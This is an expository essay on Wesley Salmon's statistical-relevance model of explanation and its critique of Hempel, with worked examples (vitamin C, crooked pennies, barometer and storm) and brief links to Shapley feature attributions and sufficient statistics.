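# Salmon's statistical-relevance model of explanation and conditional Shapley attributions

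## Explanation, probability and feature attribution: the background

The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed the statistical-relevance model of scientific explanation in *Statistical Explanation* in 1970–71. On this theory, explaining an event means listing the factors that change its probability and no others. By 1978 Salmon no longer thought that such a list was an explanation, and he turned to the causal processes behind events. Conditional Shapley values are used in machine learning to explain a predictive model's output. They give each input a share of the credit for the output, using conditional expectations to determine the size of each share.

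Philosophers of science and users of these attribution methods both have to decide which few of the countless facts around an event to mention when explaining it. Salmon began with roughly the view that a fact belongs in the explanation if learning it changes how probable the event is, but he came to think this was not good enough. His examples were colds and storms, but his reasons may well apply to software too.

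### Hempel's two models

Salmon criticized the account of explanation that Carl Hempel had developed since the 1940s. In *The Logic of Explanation*, first published in 1948, Hempel and Oppenheim held that inquiry should answer "why?" and not only "what?". In their view, an answer is an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum, describes the event to be explained. Its premises, the explanans, state particular facts and general laws.

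Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, gave a simple case. Someone puts a crystal of rock salt into the flame of a Bunsen burner, and we ask why the flame turns yellow.

> All sodium salts turn a Bunsen flame yellow.
> This crystal is a sodium salt.
> Therefore this crystal turns the flame yellow.

This is a deductive-nomological explanation ("nomological" means "involving laws"). The premises must be true, the conclusion must follow from them, and at least one premise must be a law without which the argument would fail. According to Hempel, the argument explains the yellow flame because it shows that the flame "was to be expected".

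Not every true generalisation will serve as the law. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel imagined a school board whose members all happen to be bald. That fact does not explain why one of them, Harry Smith, is bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure does explain why a particular heated gas expanded. Hempel admitted that he could not satisfactorily define the difference.

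Many scientific laws hold only for most cases, and for these Hempel had a second model, the inductive-statistical one. His example was a patient called John Jones, who had a streptococcus infection, took penicillin and got well quickly. Penicillin does not cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce the recovery. The argument has to run like this:

> The probability of recovery, given a streptococcus infection and penicillin, is close to 1.
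> Jones had a streptococcus infection and took penicillin.
> These premises make it practically certain that Jones recovered.

Hempel used "practically certain" to describe how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so the same conclusion may be nearly certain on one body of evidence and very unlikely on another. Where the law gives an exact probability r, the premises support the conclusion to degree r. For example, if an urn holds 999 white balls and one black one, the premises support "this draw was white" to degree 0.999.

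Under Hempel's high-probability requirement, the argument counts as an explanation only if r is "fairly close to 1", though he thought any exact threshold, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary. He accepted the odd consequence that the law that a fair coin lands heads half the time cannot explain why one toss came up heads. The law can explain why 10,000 tosses gave between 4,900 and 5,100 heads, because a result in that range has a probability above 0.95. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, took the requirement to show that Hempel really saw a statistical explanation as an approximation to a deductive one, with r measuring how close it comes.

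### The requirement of maximal specificity

Adding premises can weaken a statistical argument, but it never makes a valid deduction invalid. Suppose Jones had caught a penicillin-resistant strain. The probability of recovery, given penicillin and a resistant strain, is close to 0. So a second argument, with premises just as true as those of the first, makes it practically certain that Jones did not recover.

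Hempel called this the ambiguity of statistical explanation and considered it serious. He imagined a warm, sunny 27 November in Stanford. If 95 per cent of November days there are warm and sunny, we should expect such weather. But if the day before was cold and rainy, and only 20 per cent of the days after such days are warm and sunny, we should expect the opposite. Someone who knew both statistics could therefore claim to explain the weather whether or not the day was warm and sunny.

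To solve this problem, Hempel proposed the requirement of maximal specificity, which is weaker than a requirement to use all the evidence. The stronger requirement goes too far because people usually ask for an explanation when they already know that the event has happened. All their evidence then includes the event itself, and relative to that evidence its probability is 1. Under Hempel's requirement, suppose an explanation places the case b in a class F and gives the outcome G the probability P(G | F) = r. If the premises and accepted knowledge together imply that b also belongs to a narrower class F₁ inside F, they must also imply that P(G | F₁) = r. Hempel exempted probabilities that are theorems of mathematics, such as P(G | F and G) = 1, because otherwise no interesting statistical explanation of a known event could meet the requirement.

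The requirement removes the conflict between rival explanations. Suppose one argument places b in F and supports G to degree r₁, while another places b in H and supports not-G to degree r₂, with both numbers close to 1. Accepted knowledge then includes the fact that b belongs to the narrower class "F and H". If both arguments are maximally specific, P(G | F and H) = r₁ and P(not-G | F and H) = r₂. These probabilities must add up to 1, but r₁ and r₂ add up to nearly 2, so at least one of the arguments fails the requirement.

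A drawback of Hempel's requirement is that whether a statistical explanation is acceptable depends on what people know at the time, even if all its premises are true. Deductive explanations avoid this dependence because they meet the requirement automatically. If all F are G, then all members of any narrower class of F are G too.

### Vitamin C, hexed salt and birth control pills

Salmon first attacked the inductive-statistical model at a meeting in 1963. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a later history of the debate, he recalled that the example of Jones and his penicillin had at once reminded him of the claims people made for vitamin C. He therefore changed the example so that Jones had a cold. The new explanation of why Jones was practically certain to recover within a week is that he had taken vitamin C, and that nearly all colds treated with vitamin C clear up in that time.

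Salmon checked this argument against Hempel's conditions one at a time, and it meets them all. The premises are true, and they make the conclusion highly probable. The generalisation looks at least as much like a law as the one about penicillin, and the argument needs it. The argument also satisfies maximal specificity, since nothing anyone knows about Jones puts him in a narrower class with a different rate of recovery. Yet the vitamin doesn't explain his recovery, because almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, and controlled tests, as Salmon understood them, had found no difference between people who took vitamin C and people who did not.

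Maximal specificity doesn't exclude the vitamin C explanation because it rules out only classes that are too wide, such as one that groups Jones with people whose prospects differ from his, and the class of colds treated with vitamin C is too narrow. Salmon pointed out that Hempel could fix this by requiring the largest class that satisfies maximal specificity. That would be the class of all colds, so the explanation would no longer mention vitamin C.

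Henry Kyburg, the philosopher who commented on Salmon's paper at the 1963 meeting, showed that the same trouble arises outside statistics. Suppose we explain why a sample of table salt dissolves in water by saying that somebody has cast a dissolving spell on it, and that all table salt under a dissolving spell dissolves in water. The premises are true, since all table salt dissolves with or without a spell. The conclusion follows from them, and the generalisation is essential to the argument. Salmon added the example of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones does not become pregnant. Both arguments have exactly the same form as the one about the yellow flame, and because they are deductive, they automatically satisfy the requirement of maximal specificity.

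A defender of Hempel has three replies. The first is that his conditions were only ever necessary, so an argument could satisfy them all and still not explain. But Salmon noted that the 1948 paper also contained an explicit definition with necessary and sufficient conditions, and the deductive examples satisfy it. The second is that "all men who take birth control pills avoid pregnancy" is not a real law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, this reply needs a principled basis, which nobody has supplied to general satisfaction; Hempel himself had no definition of a law to appeal to. The third and better reply is that technical devices can block the deductive examples. Salmon conceded that several would, but he thought the statistical examples were harder to eliminate.

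These cases all depend on a difference between arguing and explaining. An irrelevant premise doesn't make a valid argument invalid, but someone who cites the spell to explain why the salt dissolved implies that the spell had something to do with it. Salmon later wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Hempel's conditions leave out a comparison between the probability of the outcome with the factor and its probability without it. Salmon also used psychoanalysis to make the point. Many patients lose their neurotic symptoms during treatment, but many people lose them without any treatment. Salmon did not know which rate was higher, but he claimed that one has to know before citing the treatment as an explanation.

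If explanation depends on comparing probabilities, the outcome does not have to be highly probable. Michael Scriven, another critic of Hempel, had already given the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis that develops only in people whose latent syphilis has gone untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. A doctor who knows that a patient has untreated latent syphilis should predict that the patient will not develop paresis. If the patient does develop it, the untreated syphilis still explains it, because it raised the probability from zero to about a quarter.

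### Conditional probability and common causes

The comparison needs a little mathematics. The conditional probability of B given C, written P(B | C), is the share of C cases that are also B cases:

P(B | C) = P(B and C) / P(C).

B and C are independent when P(B | C) = P(B), so that learning C does not change the probability of B. Salmon always made this comparison within some class A. C is statistically relevant to B within A when P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Whether C is relevant can depend on the class chosen. For example, taking birth control pills is relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men.

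Relevance also runs in both directions, as Salmon noted. From the definition of conditional probability it follows that

P(B | A and C) / P(B | A) = P(C | A and B) / P(C | A).

If penicillin makes recovery 1.3 times as probable, then learning that a patient recovered makes it 1.3 times as probable that the patient was given penicillin, but the recovery doesn't explain why the patient was given it.

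Two things can be relevant to each other even though neither influences the other. This happens when they share a common cause, as when a fall in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. The same would be true of vitamin C and recovery from colds if, contrary to the tests Salmon relied on, people who take the vitamin recovered more often, but only because robust people are more likely to take it. In this hypothetical case, half of all cold sufferers are robust. With or without the vitamin, 95 per cent of robust sufferers and 75 per cent of the others recover within a week. The vitamin is taken by 80 per cent of robust sufferers and 20 per cent of the others.

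Then four in five people who take vitamin C are robust, and the recovery rate among people who take it is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. Among people who do not take it, the rate is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.79. The overall rate is 0.85. Taking vitamin C is now statistically relevant to recovery within the class of colds, even though it still has no effect on recovery.

### Observing and setting

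A doctor could show that the vitamin doesn't affect recovery by giving it to everybody, robust or not. Half of the people taking it would then be robust, and the overall recovery rate would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85. If the doctor withheld it from everybody, the rate would still be 0.85.

The usual notation for setting X to x by intervention is do(X = x). P(recovery | vitamin = yes) is the recovery rate among people observed taking the vitamin, which is 0.91 here. P(recovery | do(vitamin = yes)) is the recovery rate when someone makes people take it, which is 0.85. The two differ because an intervention stops a variable's usual causes from affecting it. Once the doctor decides who takes the vitamin, robustness no longer affects who takes it and so no longer links the vitamin to recovery.

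Controlled experiments work on the same principle when researchers assign the treatment at random. Salmon said that such experiments are the way to test a therapy, and he relied on their results in the vitamin C case. But his definition of relevance is based only on the frequencies within a class, so it doesn't distinguish differences we observe from differences we can bring about.

### Models, features and attributions

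In machine learning, a predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. Each item in the description is a feature. Suppose a hospital has a model with three features: the patient's age, whether the strain of streptococcus resists penicillin, and whether the patient takes penicillin. The model gives Jones a 0.90 probability of quick recovery, while its average output over all patients is 0.70. A feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to this one output. Jones's attribution might be +0.14 for the penicillin, +0.08 for the strain and −0.02 for age. These add up to 0.20, the gap between Jones's prediction and the average. Shapley values, which come from a formula for sharing out the proceeds of joint work, always add up in this way. To calculate them, one has to decide what output to expect when one knows only some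 of Jones's features. One can fill in the unknown features with values that usually accompany the known ones, or draw values without regard to the known ones. Conditional Shapley values use the first method, which treats the known features as observed facts.

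## Homogeneous reference classes and the statistical-relevance model

Salmon compared probabilities within a class of cases. Because the result can depend on the class, his theory needed a rule for choosing one. He found it by returning to an older puzzle about what the probability of a single event could be.

### The problem of the single case

Salmon favoured the frequency interpretation of probability. On this view, the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn is the limit of the proportion of red draws as the number of draws increases indefinitely. A single draw has no such proportion, so the logician John Venn, and later the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, assigned the event to a reference class and gave it the frequency of that class.

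Every event belongs to many classes, and the same outcome can have a different frequency in each. Salmon imagined two urns on a table. The left urn holds only red balls, and the right urn holds red, white and blue balls in equal numbers. If draws alternate between the urns, a draw from the right urn belongs both to the class of all draws at the table, two thirds of which are red, and to the class of draws from that urn, a third of which are red. Hempel's warm day in November raised the same problem, since the two conflicting statistics came from two classes that both contained the day.

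Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon objected that narrowness and reliability conflict, because a narrower class usually contains fewer cases and so gives less reliable statistics. Reichenbach knew this. He regarded the probability of a single event as a useful fiction and left the choice of class largely to practical considerations.

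Salmon thought the choice of reference class should depend on relevance. To estimate whether John Smith will be alive in ten years, we consider his age, sex, occupation and health. If he is a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, his chances are much worse than those of American men in general. We ignore his eye colour and the number on his car's licence plate, because people who share them live no longer or shorter than others. So we should narrow the class whenever that changes the probability, and otherwise leave it as it is. Salmon's rule is to choose "the broadest homogeneous reference class" to which the event belongs.

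### What makes a class homogeneous

Salmon defined homogeneity using place selections, an idea he borrowed from Richard von Mises, who had needed a precise notion of randomness for his frequency theory of probability. A place selection picks members of a sequence without using the outcome in question. If the outcome is "red", then "every third draw", "every draw after a red one" and "every draw made with the left hand" are all place selections, but "every red draw" is not. A class A is homogeneous for an outcome B if no place selection within A changes the probability of B. In gambling terms, as Hanna (1986) put it in *Objective Homogeneity Relativized*, no betting system could predict B in a homogeneous class more successfully than B's overall frequency allows.

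The ban on using the outcome repairs a fault in Hempel's requirement of maximal specificity, which exempted only probabilities that are theorems of mathematics. Salmon's counterexample was the class of draws of a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the visible spectrum from violet. All these balls are red, but that is a fact about light, not a theorem. Under Hempel's wording, this class therefore counts as a narrower class with a different probability, and no class of draws can meet the requirement unless all or none of the balls are red. The class is inadmissible on Salmon's definition because we cannot know that a draw belongs to it until we have seen the ball, whereas we can see beforehand which hand someone is drawing with.

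A selection can also pick out an outcome without mentioning it. If draws 2, 5, 6, 9 and so on happen to be the red ones, a list of those positions selects exactly the red draws. In his 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, Salmon excluded such lists by allowing only selections that a computer could work out by a fixed procedure.

Salmon also considered a roulette wheel secretly rigged to a penny, so that it stops on red whenever the penny lands heads. The colours form a random sequence, so studying earlier spins would not help a gambler. But anyone who saw the penny could predict every spin, so the class of spins isn't homogeneous. Salmon therefore let selections use any events before the outcome. In Hanna's simplified version of the resulting definition, a class is objectively homogeneous if the probability of B stays the same under every selection a computer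 could make from information about earlier events.

Often we cannot tell whether a class meets this standard. Salmon called a class epistemically homogeneous when nobody knows how to divide it further, even if they suspect that a division exists. For example, doctors may believe that something determines which streptococcus infections respond to penicillin without knowing what it is. He called a class practically homogeneous when people know what would divide it but cannot divide it in practice. For example, we believe that the exact way someone throws a coin determines how it lands, but we can't measure the throw and calculate the result in time to bet.

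Salmon wanted the broadest class for two reasons. Pointless divisions leave fewer cases from which to estimate each frequency, and they can make the remaining cases more mixed. For example, if we divide all substances into table salt under a dissolving spell and everything else, the second group includes ordinary table salt along with sand and gold. This makes it less homogeneous than the class of all substances other than table salt.

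Even so, the rule doesn't always pick out a single class, as Salmon admitted. Suppose a quarter of prime-numbered draws are red, three quarters of even-numbered draws are red, and both classes are homogeneous. Draw number 2 belongs to both. Intersecting the classes doesn't help, since 2 is the only even prime and a class with one member has no long-run frequency.

A class in which every member has the outcome, or none has it, is automatically homogeneous. Determinists hold that there are no other homogeneous classes. Salmon thought that modern physicists had probably found some, such as the atoms in a sample of a radioactive element. Some of these atoms decay within the hour and others do not, but on this view no earlier difference between them changes the probability of decay.

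In his 1974 comments on Coffa, Salmon argued that Hempel had tacitly sided with the determinists. Coffa had shown that, on Hempel's account, God could never give an inductive-statistical explanation, because an omniscient being would always know enough to give a deductive one. This follows only if every class can be divided into subclasses in which all or none of the members have the outcome. Salmon believed that determinism was false, but he argued only that a theory of explanation should not settle that question about nature in advance.

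### The model

According to Salmon, a request for an explanation has the form "Why does this x, which is an A, have the property B?" We ask why this streptococcus infection cleared up, and not why this thing did. The question therefore supplies the class A that we start from, and P(B | A) is the probability of the outcome before we explain it. An explanation on the statistical-relevance (SR) model divides A by means of properties C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ and states the following:

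> P(B | A and C₁) = p₁, P(B | A and C₂) = p₂, …, P(B | A and Cₙ) = pₙ.
> x belongs to the class "A and Cₖ".

The classes "A and C₁" to "A and Cₙ" partition A into cells, so every A belongs to exactly one of them. Each cell must be homogeneous for B, and B must have a different probability in each cell. The second condition excludes vitamin C in Salmon's original example, because colds treated with the vitamin have the same probability of recovery as other colds and so belong in the same cell.

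Salmon wanted all the cells to be homogeneous, including those that do not contain x. If we explain why a sample dissolved by saying that it is table salt and all table salt dissolves, the cell of table salt is homogeneous, but the cell of other substances still mixes sugar, which dissolves, with sand, which does not. Salmon thought this was one reason such an explanation seems incomplete.

Salmon also required the cells to be homogeneous in fact, much as Hempel had required the premises of an explanation to be true, though Salmon was willing to let others settle for epistemic homogeneity. Fetzer, in *Statistical Explanations*, compared the difference between the two theories to that between truth and confirmation, since Salmon's applies to what is the case and Hempel's to what people take to be the case.

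### The crooked pennies

Salmon's clearest illustration is a game of heads and tails with two crooked pennies. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The players use them equally often and in no regular order, so the overall probability of heads is 0.5. If we assume for now that nothing else about a toss makes a difference, the partition has two cells, one for each penny, with probabilities of heads of 0.9 and 0.1. To explain why a toss came up heads, we give this partition, the two probabilities and which penny was tossed.

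Salmon also proposed a measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous. Suppose we used the overall probability p for every member of A, although the correct value for a member of cell i is pᵢ. The average of the squared errors is the variance of the cell probabilities. Salmon multiplied it by 4 so that the scale would run from 0 to 1:

degree of inhomogeneity = 4 × [w₁(p₁ − p)² + … + wₙ(pₙ − p)²],

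where wᵢ is the share of A that falls in cell i. With the two pennies, every error is 0.4 in size, so the variance is 0.16 and the degree of inhomogeneity is 0.64. If the pennies had two heads and two tails respectively, each error would be 0.5 and the degree would be 1.

Salmon then added a fair penny and had the players use all three pennies equally often. The probability of heads is still 0.5, but a third of the tosses now have an error of 0, and the degree of inhomogeneity falls to about 0.43. Learning that a toss used the fair penny doesn't change the probability of heads, so taken alone this fact is statistically irrelevant. The fair penny gets its own cell only because the remaining tosses divide into two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

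### Explaining the improbable

With three pennies in the game, learning which one was tossed can raise the probability of heads to 0.9, leave it at 0.5 or lower it to 0.1. Salmon held that the toss is explained equally well in all three cases because we have divided a mixed class into homogeneous cells, and it is "beside the point" whether the probability goes up or down.

We have already seen the probability go up but stay low in the case of paresis. A defender of Hempel could reply that we accept untreated syphilis as an explanation only because we expect medicine to complete it eventually by discovering which patients will become ill. Salmon answered with an alloy of uranium-238 and lead in which a single atom decays during a particular minute. The explanation is that the atom was uranium and not lead. Uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, so the decay remained extremely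 improbable, but physics gives us no reason to expect a further factor that would complete the explanation.

Salmon used another mixture to illustrate how explanatory information can lower an event's probability. Polonium-214 has a half-life of less than a thousandth of a second. In a mixture of polonium-214 and uranium-238, an atom of unspecified type has a fair chance of decaying within a short interval. Learning that the atom that decayed was uranium greatly lowers the probability of the decay. Yet the true account of the event is that a uranium atom decayed, which occasionally happens.

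An improbable outcome can be likely to occur at least once in many trials, but this doesn't meet the high-probability requirement for explaining its occurrence on a particular trial. A double six has a probability of only 1/36 on one throw of two dice, but it is more likely than not to turn up at least once in 25 throws. Salmon accepted this as an explanation of why double sixes occur from time to time, but it doesn't explain why one occurred on a particular throw. Similarly, an alpha particle in a uranium nucleus strikes the surrounding barrier about 10²¹ times a second, with a chance of roughly 1 in 10³⁸ of getting through each time. If high probability were necessary for explanation, nobody could explain why the particle escaped when it did.

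These cases led Salmon to deny that explanations are arguments. An argument is supposed to give us grounds for believing its conclusion, and the fact that an atom had almost no chance of decaying is no ground for believing that it decayed. He instead described an explanation as an attempt to assemble the factors relevant to an event. From these factors, we can work out how strongly to expect the event and how we should have bet on it, and Salmon thought we could ask nothing more of an explanation.

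Salmon drew support from a paradox about lotteries. Suppose we may conclude that something is true whenever its probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, we may then conclude that each ticket will lose, and therefore that no ticket will win, even though one will. If we raise the threshold, the same problem arises in a larger lottery. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had avoided the paradox by assigning probabilities to statements about single events without ever concluding that the statements were true, and Salmon did the same. Because Salmon's model has no threshold, it also avoids a difficulty that Hempel had acknowledged. If an event must have a probability of at least 0.8 to be explicable, two independent events with probabilities of 0.85 are each explicable, but their joint occurrence is not, because its probability is about 0.72.

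### One cell, two outcomes

Suppose the penny biased towards heads lands heads on one toss and tails on the next. We explain both results by saying that the players were using two crooked pennies and made the toss with the one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. A natural objection is that facts that fit both outcomes cannot be the reason why one occurred and the other did not.

Hempel's model avoids the objection that the same facts would explain both an outcome and its opposite, because the two cannot both have a probability close to 1. But the model therefore cannot explain improbable outcomes, such as tails on a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads. Salmon thought it a "peculiar prejudice" to hold that only probable events can be explained. The objection would be fatal if explanations were arguments, since the same premises cannot be good grounds for believing both a statement and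 its denial. But the same relevant factors can be listed for both outcomes without conflict, because a 0.9 probability of heads and a 0.1 probability of tails are the same fact.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the cell really is homogeneous. If two people have untreated latent syphilis and only one develops paresis, they get the same explanation unless we know of a further factor. It is reasonable to think that something is missing, and Salmon said that experience in medicine may justify looking for it. But when only one of two uranium atoms decays, the objector is asking for a difference between them that physics gives us no reason to believe in.

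Even then, one can accept that the SR model explains why the decay had the probability it had but deny that it explains the decay itself. Richard Jeffrey, who contributed to the 1971 book *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* with Salmon, thought no further explanation was needed. *Distinctions That Make Differences to Chances*, Shalizi's review of the book, summarises Jeffrey's view that we can explain why ten tosses produced a particular irregular sequence of heads and tails simply by saying that they were independent tosses of a fair coin.

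### Measuring an explanation in bits

The third contributor, the psychologist James Greeno, proposed that we judge a statistical explanation by how much information it transmits. Let Y be the outcome and X the facts that we use to explain it. The entropy of Y, written H(Y), measures our uncertainty about the outcome in bits. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

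This is 1 bit when the outcomes are equally likely, 0 when one of them is certain, and about 0.47 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know X. Greeno's measure is the reduction, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), which is known as mutual information. For the two crooked pennies it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It ranks the different versions of the game in the same order as Salmon's measure:

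| Pennies in play, used equally often | Salmon's degree of inhomogeneity | Greeno's measure |
|---|---|---|
| One fair penny | 0 | 0 bits |
| Three pennies: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.35 bits |
| Two pennies: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.53 bits |
| One two-headed, one two-tailed | 1 | 1 bit |

Greeno's measure is an average over all the tosses, so it rates the partition and not the explanation of a particular toss. A head and a tail from the same penny get the same score. As Shalizi pointed out, it also gives the explanation for Jeffrey's fair coin a strength of 0 bits, although that explanation is the strongest one possible.

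### Salmon's partition and sufficient statistics

Salmon's partition matches a concept statisticians already had, the minimal sufficient statistic. Let X describe a case in terms of certain variables. A statistic is anything we can calculate from X. It is sufficient for Y if, once we know its value, the rest of X makes no difference to the probability of Y. A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, so that it retains no unnecessary detail.

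*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) states that Salmon's construction gives the minimal sufficient partition, but defers the proof. *Understanding Deep Learning With Statistical Relevance* (Räz, 2020) proves that homogeneous partitions and minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent.

Suppose a game uses four pennies. Pennies 1 and 2 land heads with probability 0.9, and pennies 3 and 4 with probability 0.1. Players toss with either hand, which doesn't affect these probabilities. If X records the penny and the hand, it has eight possible values. The hand alone isn't a sufficient statistic, because the probability of heads depends on the penny. The penny's number is sufficient but not minimal, because it distinguishes penny 1 from penny 2 even though they have the same probability of heads. The direction of the bias is both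 sufficient and minimal, and its two values define the two cells of Salmon's partition.

The same reasoning works in general. If the cells are homogeneous, nothing else in X changes the probability of the outcome within a cell, so knowing the cell is sufficient. If all the cells have different probabilities, merging any two loses information, so the partition is minimal. Greeno's measure is therefore the same whether we use the full description or only the cell.

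The equivalence is relative to the variables someone chooses to include in X. If X left out the penny and recorded only the hand, the minimal sufficient statistic would put all the tosses in one cell with a probability of 0.5. That cell would be homogeneous relative to X but not objectively homogeneous, because the penny would still divide it.

Räz was interested in the result because of the information bottleneck, a method for compressing X into a shorter summary T that still predicts Y. The method minimises I(T; X) − β I(T; Y), where β > 0 sets the weight of prediction relative to compression. According to Shalizi and Crutchfield, Salmon's cells are the solution as β grows without limit. With a smaller β, the method shortens the summary by giving up predictive information, at a rate of 1/β bits for every bit saved. Researchers have suggested that deep neural networks implicitly solve this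 kind of problem as they learn. Räz used this suggestion to apply a version of Salmon's model, which he called "sub-causal", to these networks.

### Can a class be homogeneous enough?

Lehman (1972), in a paper also called *Statistical Explanation*, argued that scientific explanations cannot in general satisfy the homogeneity requirement, and that even epistemic homogeneity may be too much to require. Salmon's example of the pennies supports the first claim. Salmon believed that sufficiently detailed knowledge of how someone throws a coin would let us predict the result, perfectly or very reliably. If so, the tosses of a crooked penny are only practically homogeneous, and the example does not satisfy the strict version of his model.

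The second charge is plausible too. Doctors know many factors that slightly change a patient's chances of recovery. With only 20 such factors, each present or absent, a complete partition could need more than a million cells.

Salmon had a partial answer. Hempel required true premises even though we are never quite sure that our premises are true. Similarly, homogeneity can be the standard for an explanation even if we seldom know that we have met it. Salmon also allowed explanations that make the class only "more nearly homogeneous", and his measure quantifies the improvement. Suppose that the way the players throw a penny determines the outcome of every toss. The whole class of tosses then has a degree of inhomogeneity of 1. Dividing it by penny leaves two cells with a degree of 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 each, so knowing the penny removes 0.64 of the inhomogeneity. On this view, the pennies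 provide a good but incomplete explanation. However, to calculate these figures we need to know the fully homogeneous partition, and we usually don't.

Salmon meant his model mainly for explanations of particular events, which people often want for practical reasons. Meixner argued in *Homogeneity and Explanatory Depth* (1979) that the homogeneity requirement, together with the rule that one factor can screen off another, defeats this purpose, because the only satisfactory explanations would then be in the terms of the most basic physics. In the case of Jones's infection, the class of patients who took penicillin is too broad if some strains resist the drug. The class of patients with a non-resistant strain is too broad if the outcome also depends on how much of the drug reaches the bacteria, and so on down to the molecules. By this standard, a doctor who says that Jones recovered because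 of the penicillin has not given a satisfactory explanation.

Salmon's notion of practical homogeneity would allow the doctor to stop, but then what counts as an explanation depends on our interests and resources. The difficulty also arises for theories that aren't based on probabilities. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, found a similar preference for microscopic detail in early versions of interventionism, a theory that values explanations for showing how things would have been different under other conditions. The more features an explanation includes, the more of these differences it shows. Other philosophers have tried to reverse this preference. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, defended a measure on which explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics.

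Hanna argued that turning to basic physics would not settle the choice of class either, because in a world with real chance the probability of an event changes as the event approaches. Hanna imagined a device that counts radioactive decays for three moments. In each moment there are no decays with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. The device explodes at the end if it has counted at least four decays. At the start, the probability of an explosion is 11/32 (Hanna's paper mistakenly gives 5/16). If there are two decays in the first moment, none in the second and two in the third, the probability rises to 11/16 after the first moment, falls to 1/4 after the second and reaches 1 at the end.

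The class of such devices is homogeneous if we consider only what happened before the device started counting, since nothing earlier affects the decays, but not if we may also use the count after the first moment. Salmon's definition allows all information from before the outcome, and Hanna argued that this makes most explanations of everyday events trivial. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986. Early that morning the probability of an explosion may have been close to 0, but seventy seconds into the flight it was close to 1. The homogeneous class would be something like flights in which flames are already coming out of the booster rocket, and citing that class hardly explains the disaster. A more useful explanation has to use an earlier time, and Hanna saw no objective reason to choose one over another.

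Hanna accepted that Salmon's definition makes no reference to what anyone knows, so in that sense Salmon had answered Hempel. Once we fix a time, whether a class is homogeneous relative to the facts up to that time is also objective. Our interests affect only the choice of time, and Salmon could have left that choice to the person asking the question, who already chooses the class A and the outcome B. But people who ask why the shuttle exploded rarely specify a time, and the factors that belong in the answer depend on it.

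## Screening off, the barometer and common causes

Even if the time were agreed on, Salmon would still face an older objection, that one event can precede another and change its probability without helping to cause it. Salmon thought any probabilistic analysis of explanation was almost certain to meet this objection, and he answered it with a concept from his teacher Reichenbach.

### The barometer and the storm

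Michael Scriven gave the standard example in 1959. A sudden drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm quite reliably, but the drop neither causes nor explains the storm. Widespread atmospheric conditions cause the storm, and the drop is only a symptom of them. Scriven concluded that a correlation is enough for a prediction but not for an explanation.

Salmon saw that the example threatened his model. If we divide the class of all days near a certain house into days when the barometer drops and days when it does not, storms are much more frequent on the days when it drops. This makes the division statistically relevant, and the new classes are more homogeneous than the old one. The drop in the barometer therefore seems to explain the storm.

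Suppose that the air pressure is low on half of all days. The barometer agrees with the pressure on 90 per cent of days, and its errors have nothing to do with the weather. Storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and on 20 per cent of the others. In 1,000 days we should expect these frequencies:

| Pressure | Barometer reading | Days | Days with storms | Frequency of storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
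| Low | Low | 450 | 360 | 0.80 |
| Low | Not low | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Not low | Low | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Not low | Not low | 450 | 90 | 0.20 |

Storms follow on 500 of the 1,000 days, so the overall probability of a storm is 0.50. The barometer reads low on 500 days, and storms follow on 370 of them. A low reading raises the probability of a storm from 0.50 to 0.74. But if we know that the pressure is low, the probability is 0.80 whatever the barometer reads.

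Reichenbach's term for this relation was "screening off". In Salmon's definition, D screens off C from B within class A when

P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C).

The probability of a storm is 0.80 given low pressure, 0.80 given both low pressure and a low reading, and 0.74 given a low reading, so low pressure screens off the reading from the storm. The reading does not screen off the pressure, because on a day with a low reading, learning that the pressure is low still raises the probability of a storm from 0.74 to 0.80. Although statistical relevance is symmetric, screening off therefore distinguishes the pressure from the reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* describes this asymmetry as a bridge between statistical and causal relevance. Screening off does not distinguish the reading from the storm, however, because low pressure also screens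 off the storm from the reading. On low-pressure days, the reading is low 90 per cent of the time whether or not a storm follows.

Salmon's screening-off rule requires us to drop any factor that another factor screens off. In this example, the rule follows from conditions already in the SR model. A partition by barometer reading fails because its cells aren't homogeneous. The 500 days with a low reading include 450 with a storm probability of 0.80 and 50 with a storm probability of 0.20. A partition by both pressure and reading has four cells but only two different probabilities, so we have to merge the cells with equal probabilities, which leaves a partition by pressure alone. On Salmon's measure, the barometer reading alone removes 0.23 of the inhomogeneity, while pressure removes 0.36 with or without the barometer reading.

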